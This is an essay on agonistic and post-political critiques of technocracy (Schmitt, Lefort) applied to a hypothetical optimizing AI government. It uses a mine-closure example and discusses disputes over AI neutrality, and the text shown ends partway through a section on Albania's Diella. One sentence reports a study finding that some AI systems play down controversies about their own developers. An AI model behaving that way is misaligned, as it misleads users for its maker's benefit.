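# Agonistic and post-political critiques of consensus and technocratic rule, and what they imply for government by AI

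## Consensus, expert rule and the idea of government by an optimizing AI

Agonistic and post-political critiques in political theory reject the hope that good government could end conflict over public goals. Agonistic theorists, whose name comes from the Greek word for a contest, hold that struggle between opponents who accept each other's right to take part is permanent in democracy. "Post-political" describes a condition in which parties and experts agree on the main goals and elections decide only who carries them out. The critics mainly target technocracy, which is rule justified by expert knowledge rather than by election or popular will, and theories that base democracy on consensus.

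Most of the founding texts are decades older than any AI system that could help to run a country. They bear on AI because one way of using it in government would be an unusually pure form of technocracy. An optimizing AI government is an AI system that chooses public policy by maximizing a stated measure of success and has the authority to carry out its choices. The tools legislatures already use lack that authority. *Exacerbating, alleviating, or overcoming?* (Nasi 2025) lists several, including a program that transcribes the sittings of the Estonian parliament and a model that the US Congress uses to study how economic growth and the federal budget affect each other. A few projects have been more ambitious. The makers of Sam, a virtual politician in New Zealand, hoped to enter it in the 2020 general election as a "truly neutral" candidate, but the project failed. Nasi found such attempts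 rare and without wide support.

### Two accounts of democracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* defines democracy as a way of making binding group decisions in which the participants are in some sense equal at an essential stage. Theorists disagree about what the participants should do at that stage. On the aggregative account, they register preferences, which a procedure then adds up. On the deliberative account, they give each other reasons, and a decision is legitimate when free and equal citizens could accept it after reasoned discussion.

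The aggregative account began with Schumpeter's attack on the eighteenth-century view that there is a common good which any normal person can see by rational argument, and that elected representatives exist to carry it out. In *The Classical Doctrine of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he objected that people mean different things by the common good, and that logic cannot remove the differences because they concern what life and society should be. Even agreement on an end would leave the particular decisions open, since everyone may want health and still disagree about vaccination. Without a common good for individual wills to converge on, he argued, "the will of the people" had no definite object either. He proposed a much more modest definition of democracy as an arrangement in which individuals win the power to decide by competing for votes.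 The electorate produces a government and can evict it.

Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, turned this into a formal model. In the model, parties seek office for its income, prestige and power, and devise policies to win votes. Voters compare what they gained under the government with what they think the opposition would have given them. If everyone had complete information, each citizen's preferences would carry the same weight, because each has one vote. But when information takes time or money to obtain, people with the means to persuade others have more influence, even though everyone still has one vote.

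Downs's government is also an optimizer, since it maximizes votes. But votes depend on what citizens want, so no official has to specify how many jobs a case of lung disease is worth. Downs contrasted this with welfare economists' usual assumption that government should maximize social welfare. He pointed out that nobody agrees on what social welfare means or how to maximize it, and cited the economist Kenneth Arrow's conclusion that no rational method exists without strong restrictions on people's preferences.

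Three voters are deciding whether to keep a mine as it is, fit it with filters, or close it. The first ranks the options keep, filter, close. The second ranks them filter, close, keep, and the third ranks them close, keep, filter. Two of the three prefer keeping to filtering, two prefer filtering to closing, and two prefer closing to keeping. These majority preferences form a cycle, so an optimizer looking for the group's ranking would not find one.

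Deliberative democrats thought the aggregative picture had removed the moral content from politics. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, divides them into two schools, one following the American philosopher John Rawls and the other the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and opposes both.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, observed that free institutions produce lasting disagreement about the meaning, value and purpose of life. He thought that only the oppressive use of state power could keep a society united around a single doctrine on such matters. But citizens might share a conception of justice for their main political, social and economic institutions, which they can each affirm from within their own religion or philosophy. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a modus vivendi, a truce that holds only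 as long as the balance of interests does. The consensus covers only the framework of institutions, so a regional government whose members fully shared it could still not know what to do about a mine.

Habermas emphasized the conditions of discussion. His ideal is inclusive critical discussion, free of social and economic pressure, among people who treat each other as equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* finds this ideal already in his description of the salons. Mouffe takes a more exact version from his follower Seyla Benhabib, in which everyone has the same chance to speak, to question and to open debate, and anyone may challenge the topic, the rules of the discussion and how they are applied. Habermas did not expect any debate to meet these conditions in full, but the closer a debate comes to them, the more likely its outcome is to serve interests everyone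 shares. He also excluded some matters from this ideal, including questions about the good life and distributive conflicts between interest groups, which may have to end in compromise. A quarrel over a mine would probably be at least partly distributive.

Each account suggests a way to design an AI government. Its designers could collect everyone's preferences and have the system satisfy as many as possible, or they could wait for citizens to agree on principles and have the system apply them.

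### Rule by those who know

The case for expert rule is much older than either account. Plato argued that philosophers should rule because most people lack the talent for difficult political questions and politicians who need their support end up flattering them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as epistocracy, the philosopher David Estlund's term for rule by experts. It also presents what Estlund calls the demographic objection, that any test of expertise is likely to select people of similar background who share biases. On Nasi's account, an AI would not escape this objection by having no social class or home town, because AI systems learn from data that people generated and carry the values of their developers.

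Schumpeter gave one of the better arguments for doing without democracy, although he was defending a theory of it. In 1801 Napoleon, then effectively a military dictator, reached a religious settlement with the pope. A democratic attempt to settle the matter would most likely have ended in deadlock, because the anticlerical side would never have conceded so much voluntarily and the Catholic side would have demanded more. Yet both sides could accept the terms once they were imposed, and the settlement was very popular. Schumpeter concluded that government by the people would often fail if judged by whether people are satisfied with the results in the long run. An advocate of AI rule could make the same argument, but it rests on favourable cases and does not show how often imposed settlements go wrong.

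Nasi summarizes a recent version by the scholar Henrik Skaug Sætra, who holds that AI could serve political goals better than the present representative system, provided that people keep control over society's direction and fundamental goals and have backup mechanisms. Nasi contrasts this with the philosopher Daniel Innerarity's view that people can share values and have all the data and still find no single best outcome. Nasi infers that an AI takeover of politics would be impossible, because the systems could never supply a definitive solution. That inference seems too quick, since governments act on less than definitive solutions every day and an AI with authority could do the same. Innerarity's point shows only that the AI's answer would not be the uniquely correct one.

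Officials might still present an optimizing AI's decision as correct. This would be depoliticization, which means treating a choice between contested ends as a technical or settled matter. The classical doctrine that Schumpeter attacked compared specialists serving the people to a doctor serving a patient who wants to get well. The comparison works because the patient wants one thing, whereas a region that wants both wages and clean air may have to trade one against the other.

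### The mine

Suppose an AI has to decide whether a region keeps its mine. It uses an objective function, the formula an optimizer uses to score outcomes, which includes a weight for each goal. Here the goals are jobs and health. The AI scores each option from 0 to 100 on both, and the two weights add up to 1.

| Option | Jobs score | Health score | Total with jobs weight 0.5 | Total with jobs weight 0.6 |
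|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the mine | 80 | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Close the mine | 40 | 75 | 57.5 | 54 |

With equal weights the AI closes the mine, and with a weight of 0.6 on jobs it keeps the mine open. If *w* is the weight on jobs and 1 − *w* the weight on health, keeping the mine scores 80*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 50*w*, and closing it scores 40*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 − 35*w*. The scores are equal when 85*w* = 45, so the decision flips at *w* ≈ 0.53. It flips because the two ends are weighted differently, with no change in the data. Even perfect forecasts of jobs and illness would not determine what *w* should be.

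Rankings can also enter in less visible ways. If the analysts shrink the health scale by a fifth, so that 30 becomes 24 and 75 becomes 60, keeping the mine open wins at equal weights, 52 to 50. If they drop the weights and tell the AI to pick the option whose worse score is higher, closing wins, 40 to 30, but a preference for balanced outcomes is also a view about ends. Leaving the formula unwritten does not help either. The definition of AI from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", as Nasi notes. An AI that learned from past decisions and kept this mine open would be acting as if jobs had a weight of at least 0.53.

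The example could also include herders who graze animals on the land around the mine without legal title and appear in no dataset. Giving them a low weight would at least be a decision about them, but nothing that happens to them affects any of the four scores, so they are left out whatever the value of *w*.

### The charge the critics share

The four theorists at the centre of this debate, Carl Schmitt, Claude Lefort, Jacques Rancière and Chantal Mouffe, would object to such a government for different reasons. Their objections have a common core, though none of them put it in quite this form:

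1. An optimizer needs a ranking of ends, whether someone writes it into the objective function or the system's choices imply it.
2. In a free society people dispute that ranking, and neither more data nor better reasoning will end the dispute.
3. So whoever fixes the ranking has decided a political question.

If officials then announce that the model found the best policy, they have depoliticized the decision. The critics would add that the government is no longer democratic if citizens cannot reopen that decision. The argument would apply equally to a ministry that did the same calculation on paper, because nothing in it depends on using a machine.

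The step most open to challenge is the claim that the dispute over ends is permanent. It has support from writers who are not agonists. Schumpeter held that ultimate values lie beyond the reach of logic. Rawls called rival conceptions of the good "incommensurable", by which he meant the political fact that citizens have no shared understanding of how to measure one against another when they settle questions of justice. But Rawls was writing about whole views of life, whereas jobs and health are things nearly everyone wants in some amount. Schumpeter himself thought a fair compromise most likely on questions of degree, such as how much to spend on unemployment relief. A region might well settle on a jobs weight of 0.55 and be content with it for years. The step looks much stronger for a question like whether the herders' way of life gives them a claim against the mine.

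The conclusion also leaves open who fixes the weight. A parliament could vote on it and vote again the following year, which is close to what Sætra has in mind. But that division of labour runs into the problem Schumpeter raised about vaccination. Even with the weight fixed at 0.5, someone has to decide whether "health" means injuries underground or asthma in the town, and how much an illness thirty years away counts against one this winter. These are also disputes about ends, and a parliament that settled only the weight would leave them to the system or its engineers.

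### Four critics and one word

Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German legal theorist and an enemy of liberalism who wrote his main texts on the subject in the late 1920s and early 1930s. He denied that technology could provide neutral ground. Verovšek (2026), in *Habermas’s Gaza Misjudgment Does Not Doom His Legacy*, calls Schmitt a Nazi jurist and says Habermas opposed Schmitt's ideas throughout his own career. The other three come from the left. Lefort (1924–2010), a French philosopher, published his central essays on democracy in the late 1970s and the 1980s and argued that democratic power belongs to no one. Rancière, a French philosopher born in 1940, asked who gets counted as a participant at all, most fully in *Disagreement* (1995). Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist born in 1943, has written since the 1980s about how a democracy can turn enemies into adversaries.

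Schmitt, Lefort, Mouffe and Rancière use "politics" and "the political" in incompatible senses. For Schmitt, "the political" is the distinction between friend and enemy. For Lefort, it is the way a society takes shape as a whole, and politics in the everyday sense is one activity within it. Mouffe calls the antagonism present in human relations "the political", and the practices and institutions that try to order it "politics". Rancière nearly reverses her usage. He calls the order that assigns everyone a place "police", and keeps "politics" for its disruption by people it did not count. Suppose a region holds a public hearing on a mine for all registered interests, and herders who are not registered walk in and demand to speak as equals. Mouffe would call the hearing politics, while Rancière would call it police and say that politics began when the herders walked in. The claim that AI government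 would abolish politics could therefore be true in one of these two senses and false in the other.

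## Schmitt: why technology cannot serve as neutral ground

Of the four critics, Schmitt wrote most directly about technology. In 1929 he gave a lecture in Barcelona, *Das Zeitalter der Neutralisierungen und Entpolitisierungen* ("The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations"), and three years later he added it to *The Concept of the Political*, his book on friends and enemies. The 2007 English edition includes both texts. The lecture addresses a hope common at the time, that technical progress would give people shared ground on which they had nothing left to fight about. Schmitt called moving public life onto such ground "neutralization". He thought Europeans had been attempting it for four centuries and that technology would disappoint them as the earlier grounds had.

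### The search for neutral ground

Schmitt argued that the intellectual elite of each period treats one area of life as decisive and expects that once its problems are solved, problems elsewhere will solve themselves. He called this area the central domain.

| Century | Central domain | Leading type of intellectual | What people expected to take care of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | Theology | Theologian and preacher | Correct answers to questions of faith |
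| 17th | Metaphysics | Builder of scholarly systems | A "natural" system of religion, morality and law |
| 18th | Humanitarian morality | Enlightenment author | Education and virtue |
| 19th | Economics | Economic expert, above all Marx | The right production and distribution of goods |
| 20th | Technology | Apparently none | New inventions |

The central domain affects what words mean. "Progress" meant moral improvement in the eighteenth century, but by Schmitt's time it meant economic or technical improvement, with moral improvement as a by-product at best. The central domain also affects what shocks people. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 prompted a great deal of moralizing literature, but Schmitt thought his contemporaries would hardly notice a similar event, though they would take an acute interest in a currency collapse.

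After the religious struggles of the sixteenth century, European thinkers set aside the theological doctrines that people kept fighting over and looked for premises that everyone could accept, and faith became a private matter. Schmitt considered this the most consequential shift in European intellectual history because it set the direction for all the later ones. But people brought their opposed interests to the new common ground and soon fought there too. Wars of religion gave way to national wars and finally to economic ones.

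Technology seemed likely to break the pattern. Technical problems are more factual and easier to solve than theological, moral and even economic questions, which people can debate forever. Every nation, class and religion also uses technology. Radio carries news of all kinds, and the post office delivers parcels regardless of their contents.

Schmitt drew the opposite conclusion from that last point. Precisely because technology serves everyone, he wrote, it is not neutral. His reasoning has roughly five steps:

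1. An arbiter needs a standard for preferring one side of a dispute to the other.
2. Technology supplies means, and no political answer follows from technical principles alone.
3. So the people who use the technology have to supply the standard.
4. Every side in a conflict can use a technology that serves everyone, and the more useful it is, the more likely they are to do so.
5. Technology therefore becomes a weapon in disputes and cannot be the arbiter of them.

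His examples support the third step well. The printing press led to freedom of the press, but by 1929 radio was controlled by a monopoly and film was censored. The inventors had not chosen these outcomes. Engineers also had not become the ruling class that Saint-Simon, an early French socialist, expected them to be in industrial society.

The fifth step is the weakest. A land surveyor will work for either of two neighbours, but a survey often settles their quarrel about a boundary. The philosopher Leo Strauss, whose 1932 notes on Schmitt appear in the same volume, came close to explaining why. He held that people can in principle always agree on the means to a fixed end but always quarrel over the ends themselves. The survey works because both neighbours accept that the deed determines who owns what. Strauss overstated how far people can agree on means, since people who all want less crime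 still disagree about prisons. But Schmitt's conclusion seems to hold mainly for disputes about ends, and techniques seem to settle disputes about facts fairly often.

### The belief in technology

Schmitt distinguished technology from the belief in technology, which he called the spirit of technicity. An earlier generation of German writers, including the sociologist Max Weber, had feared that a soulless mechanism was overpowering culture. Schmitt thought they had confused machines with people's faith in machines. People with this faith believed in unlimited human power over nature, including human nature, and in unlimited prosperity. He allowed that the faith might be "evil and demonic" but denied that it was mechanical. He thought that the masses of the industrial countries had gone straight from believing in miracles and an afterlife to believing in technical miracles, and that the Soviet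 state had put the new faith into practice.

The distinction between the belief and the machines matters because only the belief contains a political programme. A commentary from Telos Press traces the belief to a psychological need for reassurance that something is absolutely neutral. If Schmitt was right, anyone who proposes that a machine should govern is taking a political position, and opponents may treat it as one. Bates (2020), in *The political theology of entropy*, finds the same fantasy in the Silicon Valley idea, described by the writer Evgeny Morozov, that data and learning algorithms can solve the main problems of human life.

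Bates also warns that automated systems might dissolve politics, because they absorb every exception into a new prediction and leave no moment at which anyone decides or objects. Schmitt predicted instead that any strong political movement would take hold of technology, and he left open which one would master it. If he is right that every neutral ground turns into a battlefield, there is less reason to fear that automation will end conflict and more reason to ask who will control it.

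### Friend and enemy

Schmitt expects conflict to return because of how he defines the political. In his account, moral judgments depend on the distinction between good and evil, economic ones on profitable and unprofitable, and political ones on friend and enemy. An enemy in his sense is a group that one's own group might fight in a war. Its members need not be wicked or personally hated. The political has no subject matter of its own, so a quarrel about religion or wages becomes political when it is strong enough to divide people into groups that might kill each other. Even pacifists would become a political force if they opposed war strongly enough to fight one against non-pacifists.

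On this definition, people can become enemies over any subject. Schmitt also held that in the extreme case only the participants can judge whether the other side threatens their way of life, and that no general rule or disinterested third party can decide this for them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* argues that this claim rests on a poor analogy with self-defence. Someone under attack cannot leave it to a third person to decide whether to fight back. But an individual's life is at stake, whereas a political community can disappear while all its members survive. A group also forms its identity partly by naming its enemies, so it is not simply defending something that already existed.

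Schmitt also makes a smaller observation in the book that is easier to accept. He noticed that people call their opponents "political" to present themselves as purely scientific or purely legal, and therefore superior. His example was the payments the victors imposed on Germany after the First World War. "Reparations" sounded more legal and peaceful than "tribute", and therefore did more to condemn the loser.

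### An AI as referee

Suppose a mining company and herders disagree over whether a mine may expand onto grazing land, and both agree to accept an AI as an impartial referee. Schmitt would have expected the fight to move to the choice of AI, including who builds it, which records it learns from and who may alter it afterwards, because both sides still want the land. If the expansion would end the herders' way of life, they have little reason to accept a ruling for the mine from any referee, and Schmitt's claim about the extreme case looks plausible even if nobody is close to violence. But if both sides already accept a legal limit on dust and disagree only about whether the mine exceeds it, an AI that measured dust accurately could well end the argument.

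An AI referee does differ from the technologies Schmitt had in mind, because it would apply a standard, contrary to his second step. The post office delivers parcels without examining their contents, whereas an AI would examine them and rule on which should arrive. Gnerre's *Neutralization, Technology, Algorithm* quotes a passage from Schmitt's work on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes in which he dismisses as absurd the idea that a traffic light makes decisions when it changes. That may be right about the light, but people chose its timing, and people also choose what an AI learns from and what it maximizes. Schmitt's conclusion therefore still holds, but for a reason he did not give. He thought technology too empty to be an arbiter, whereas an AI may already contain somebody's preferences.

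Those preferences may favour the developer. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that some AI systems selectively play down controversies about the companies that developed them. A herder would have reason to ask whether the mining company was connected to the referee's developer.

### Fights over AI

If Schmitt was right, people should already be fighting over AI. They are, although the fights concern quite different things.

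On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), names a single dogma, diversity, equity and inclusion. A historian could check some of its complaints about accuracy, such as the complaint that one model changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. But the order also lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort a model's output, and Americans disagree about whether such racism exists. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Trump promised AI of "strict impartiality" in the same speech in which he attacked "woke Marxist lunacy". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a sheet about the order, quotes a member of Congress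 on "coordinated attacks" against diversity policies.

This is close to the manoeuvre Schmitt described, in which one side claims the nonpolitical position for itself. More workably, the order also lets developers build in ideological judgments if users can readily see them, and a vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) supports Schmitt in part. It argues that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are also a position, and that a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer. But it also recommends ways to approximate neutrality. If neutrality comes in degrees, one AI referee can be fairer than another, and Schmitt's case against absolutely neutral ground does not rule that out.

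The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was over terms of use that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses", and when it refused he declared its product a supply chain risk. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the argument against him in court that officials normally reserve this label for companies from adversary countries, and that a government can choose not to buy a model it dislikes.

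A judge in California ruled for Anthropic in March. But in April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", MeriTalk reports. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for regarding the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny. The California and Washington rulings do not flatly contradict each other because, as the government argued, they concern separate designations under different statutes (MLex, *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation*, 2026).

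In October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

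This dispute fits Schmitt's third step well, since the two sides disagreed about who supplies the standard. The department wanted a tool it could use for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to keep two limits. The department could reply that its wording left the standard to the law and not to a private company. Davutoğlu argues in *How AI is becoming a core instrument of state power* that the neutral image of such companies was itself a political position, and that it has become harder to maintain as governments treat their models as strategic assets. Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy fits the dispute less well. The label may have suggested enmity, but both sides argued before judges under general rules, and Schmitt thought real enemies could not settle a conflict that way. The April order is closer to his view because it showed deference in wartime.

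Many American towns have also fought over data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opponents commonly object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. A town might object to a mine for similar reasons, and a resident could oppose a data center while using a chatbot every day.

The disputes over data centers are about where to build them, and the Pentagon case was mostly about an owner's control. Only the argument over "woke AI" was directly about what the models produce, and so about the technology itself. Even that is incomplete evidence for Schmitt's sequence, in which people first accept a new ground as neutral and then quarrel over it, because Americans do not seem ever to have accepted AI as an impartial judge of their politics.

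### Without the sovereign

Schmitt's history is schematic, as he partly admitted. He said that he was describing only European elites over four centuries, that older stages survive alongside newer ones, and that he had found no law of history. Yet he also wrote that neutral ground "always" becomes an arena of struggle, without citing in the lecture any war over metaphysics or eighteenth-century morality. He also gives the first neutralization little credit. Western Europeans largely stopped killing each other over theology, and moving a quarrel to less lethal ground is worth something even if the quarrel goes on. Schmitt might have answered that wars had become fewer but more ferocious.

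The more serious objection concerns where Schmitt's thinking led. He joined the Nazi party in May 1933, defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, and worked to purge German legal scholarship of Jewish influence. He remained unrepentant after the war. Scholars disagree about how far this discredits his earlier work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sympathetic readers treat his 1920s analysis as separable from his Nazism, which they see as largely opportunism, while others see continuity between his ideas of law and sovereignty and fascist ideology. *Carl Schmitt’s Historicity between Theology and Technology* (Smeltzer, 2019) argues that English-language scholarship sanitized him.

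The continuity is easiest to see in his remedy. Schmitt held that every legal order rests on a sovereign, whom he defined as whoever decides when an emergency justifies suspending the law. In a divided society, the sovereign would also have to make the people homogeneous by suppressing or expelling those who did not share its view of who the enemy was. None of this follows from the lecture. If a machine cannot supply the standard, people must, but those people could be a parliament that votes every year. Schmitt did argue that general laws never settle how officials should apply them to particular cases. The encyclopedia replies that a law can also specify who has the power to apply it. Schmitt's answer was that no law can govern a total emergency. That may be true, but a region deciding how much weight to give jobs is not facing an emergency.

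Schmitt also wanted enmity to continue. He conceded that a world without politics might one day be possible, but objected that life in it would be shallow, consisting of consumption and entertainment. Even if that were so, it would not show that readiness to kill for a community makes life meaningful. His argument about technology does not depend on this preference. One can accept that somebody always supplies the standard a machine applies, and that people will compete to control a supposedly neutral referee, without wanting enemies or a dictator. Mouffe, for example, shares Schmitt's view that conflict is permanent but wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries.

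## Lefort: power that belongs to no one, and whether an AI could occupy it

Claude Lefort thought that democracy begins when nobody can have the last word about what a society stands for, whereas Schmitt thought that somebody must have it and wanted that to be a sovereign.

Lefort came to this view by studying the Soviet Union. As a young man he belonged to a Trotskyist party whose members believed that the Soviet Union had a sound economic base, because it had abolished private property, but a bad government. In a conversation with the historian Pierre Rosanvallon, published as *Trial by Politics* (2013), he recalled deciding that this was absurd. He thought the regime's real novelty was that power could reach every part of society through a single party. To understand that, he had to work out what was different about power in a democracy.

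### The king's body

Lefort gave his answer in two essays of the early 1980s, "The Question of Democracy" and "The Permanence of the Theologico-Political?", both in English in *Democracy and Political Theory* (1988). Political scientists study parties and governments as one area of life, next to the economy and the law. Lefort thought they skip the question of how a society comes to have such separate areas, and how its members come to see it as one society. He argued that members need some point from which to picture the whole, and that power provides it.

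Under the old European monarchy, that point was the king's body. Subjects saw the king as a mediator between themselves and God, and later a higher justice or reason. His body was mortal, but also immortal because it stood for a kingdom that outlived him. People pictured the kingdom as a body too, so its ranks seemed to rest on something unconditional, and everyone had a rough sense of what they were to one another. Lefort denied that this was despotism, because the king stood above the laws but was also subject to law, since he answered to something higher.

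The democratic revolution removed the king's body and put no other body in its place. "The locus of power becomes an empty place," Lefort wrote. Some people still govern, but they win power in a contest with permanent rules, hold it for a time, and cannot claim to be what holds society together. The people have not simply taken the king's seat either. Politicians appeal to "the people" constantly, but citizens disagree about who the people are and what they want. Rosanvallon mentions that the artists of the French Revolution could not work out how to depict them, and that Paris ended up with an enormous plaster colossus carrying a banner that read "the people". (Rancière disputes this history, since he finds the same division within the people in ancient Athens.)

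The king had also joined power to law and knowledge, and without him the three separated. Law no longer has a source that a ruler can point to, so people can argue about its foundations as well as its contents. Scientists and scholars set their own standards of truth and keep revising them. A minister can therefore issue an order, a judge can find it unlawful, and a scientist can show that it rests on a mistake, and none of them can do the others' work.

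Lefort called the result "the dissolution of the markers of certainty", meaning that people lose any final basis for saying who should rule, what is just, or how they stand in relation to one another. He thought this dangerous but also valuable, because it leaves every established law open to question. Groups that no law yet recognizes can claim rights in public, and he thought such claims renew democracy.

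### More than a change of office-holders

Lefort's phrases are easy to quote and easy to make trivial. Marchart (2000), in *Division and Democracy*, complains that readers reduce the empty place of power to the observation that nobody in a democracy rules arbitrarily any more. The remark that offices change hands would be just as thin. In Marchart's reconstruction the argument is about something deeper:

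1. No society has a natural or divine foundation that settles what it is. This was as true of monarchies as it is of democracies.
2. People still need some picture of their society as a whole. The position from which they picture it therefore remains, even when nobody fills it.
3. Other regimes hide the lack of a foundation, whereas a democracy has institutions that acknowledge it.

Lefort's claim is therefore about how a society represents itself. Voters might re-elect the same prime minister for twenty years and still leave the place of power empty, as long as everyone treats her as someone who could lose. A one-party state fills that place even if it changes its leader every five years, because each leader speaks for a party that claims to be the people.

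Schumpeter thought elections existed to produce a government. Marchart calls that result almost a side effect. On his reading, elections matter because they regularly empty the place of power, and because they move conflicts between classes and interests onto a public stage where everyone can see that such conflicts are legitimate. Lefort noticed the paradox that just when the people are supposed to express their will, the vote breaks them up into individuals and counts them. "Number replaces substance," he wrote. If 52 per cent vote to close a mine and 48 per cent vote to keep it open, the count shows a division and no single will.

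Lefort took the idea that a society can live with such division from Machiavelli, who held that the nobles of a city want to command and the people want not to be commanded. Neither side can get everything it wants, but by fighting over what their city should be, both treat it as the same city. As Marchart puts it, the struggle over the common good itself binds them. This seems right about miners and asthma sufferers who lobby the same parliament, but it is less convincing about groups that want to secede or destroy each other. Marchart accepts that conflict with no symbolic outlet would end in violence, which suggests that the public stage holds people together at least as much as the conflict does.

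### How a party fills the place

Lefort saw totalitarianism as a danger that democracy creates. When war or economic collapse makes people insecure, their conflicts become too severe for the political contest to handle, and politicians appear to serve only themselves. The empty place of power then looks like a real vacuum, and people begin to long for an undivided society.

A party claims to represent the entire people and treats any other claim to do so as illegitimate. In the communist version, the people are identical with the proletariat, the proletariat with the party, and the party with its leadership and finally with one man. Lefort called this man the "egocrat", a word he took from the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Fascists put the nation where communists put the proletariat. Unlike a king, the egocrat answers to nothing higher. Since the people are supposed to be one,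 the regime has to attribute disagreement to enemies outside the people, and it keeps identifying new ones.

Power, law and knowledge also merge again. The party claims to know the "ultimate goals of society" and decides what is lawful on that basis. Its leaders can bend the doctrine to suit the circumstances, but experience can never refute it.

Lefort noticed that these regimes pictured society both as a body, whose members all depend on each other, and as a machine, which people build and can rebuild. He traced the machine image to a nineteenth-century project of organizing social relations by technical reason, with human beings as the raw material. An optimizing AI government could be a later version of that project, without the image of society as a body.

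### An optimizer that knows, legislates and enforces

Suppose a regional council votes to close a mine. The miners sue because the closure breaks their contracts, and an epidemiologist argues that the town's asthma comes from traffic rather than the mine. Whoever wins these arguments, voters can keep the council or remove it at the next election.

Now suppose that one optimizing AI forecasts jobs and illness, issues the closure order, and interprets the law under which the miners complain. Whether the order was lawful then depends on whether enforcing the contracts would raise the AI's score. The epidemiologist's finding has no effect unless the system accepts it as data. Every check on the decision uses the same objective function that produced it, which is very close to what Lefort meant by the merging of power, law and knowledge.

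Much of Lefort's picture of totalitarianism would not apply, though, because an optimizer would not require enemies, a mass movement or a doctrine that everyone must repeat. It would also learn from experience in a way the party could not. If asthma rates stayed the same after the mine closed, a well-built system would lower its estimate of the harm the mine had done. But no asthma data could correct the weight it put on jobs. Such a government's factual beliefs would be easier to correct than the party's, but its goals would be just as closed to challenge unless someone outside the system could change the weights.

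It would also give the region a different picture of itself from the one an election gives. After a vote, the 48 per cent who lost know how many they are and can try to win over a few of the others. The total score for closing the mine doesn't show that the miners lost, because the system has already subtracted their loss. The government could publish a breakdown of who gained and who lost, but nobody would need the losers' support next time.

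The objection is weaker if the AI does only part of this work. If independent judges can overturn its orders and scientists can force it to correct its data, the AI looks more like a very powerful ministry.

### A machine that embodies no one

A defender of AI rule could use Lefort's theory to argue for it. In Lefort's account, kings and party leaders filled the place of power because they claimed to embody society. A machine has no family, class or party, and hardly anyone would mistake it for the nation. Politicians are much more tempted to present themselves as the voice of the people. When Rosanvallon remarked that politicians had rarely embraced Lefort's definition of democracy, Lefort replied that it was not in their interest to do so. The defender could conclude that a machine without interests might be the only ruler able to leave the place of power empty.

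This is a good argument, but it leaves out a distinction Lefort makes in the second essay. He pointed out that "power belongs to no one" can mean "power belongs to none of us". The ancient Greeks meant this when they said that power lay "in the middle", and they already had a definite idea of who they were and where their community ended. For Lefort, the place of power is empty only when that idea is also open to dispute. Under an AI government, it could be that no citizen ruled but the objective function still fixed what their society was for. Lefort did not always insist on the distinction, and in the conversation with Rosanvallon he offered "a power belonging to no one" as the simpler way of putting his idea.

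The defender's argument also leaves out the competition for power. The place of power stays empty because people compete for it and the winners eventually have to leave. If a machine cannot lose power, that competition is over, even if the machine embodies nobody. Fixed terms or rival AI systems would restore some competition, though not much if every candidate pursued the same objective function.

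Impersonal power has a further drawback, which Lefort took from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. Tocqueville saw that once power no longer belongs to particular people, it seems to belong to nobody and may therefore come to take charge of everything. Lefort agreed that the modern state's impersonality helps it dominate social life, but thought that political competition and social conflict hold it in check. Near the end of his life he told Rosanvallon that people should fear "a power that puts society to sleep" and reforms schools or courts without consulting anyone or provoking any mobilization. People who cannot tell who made a decision have nobody to petition or vote out.

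Friendly communication might make this worse. Marchart describes what Lefort called the "invisible ideology" of mass media. In a televised discussion, rulers and ruled seem equal and everything seems open to question, while the conflicts outside the studio are hidden. An AI that patiently explained each decision to each citizen could create a similar impression without letting any of them change anything.

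Still, a machine's power can be visible. A government could publish that its machine gives jobs a weight of 0.5, and the miners would then know more about the machine's priorities than most cabinets reveal about theirs. The complaint about invisible power would largely fail against such a system. The complaint about the missing contest would remain, because the miners could read the weight but not change it.

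### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system as a member of his next government. Diella, whose name means "sun", had begun that January as a chatbot on the state's online services platform, and later became a talking figure in traditional dress. Anliker, of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung, reports that the state information agency AKSHI, which answers directly to Rama, developed it with Microsoft. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible".

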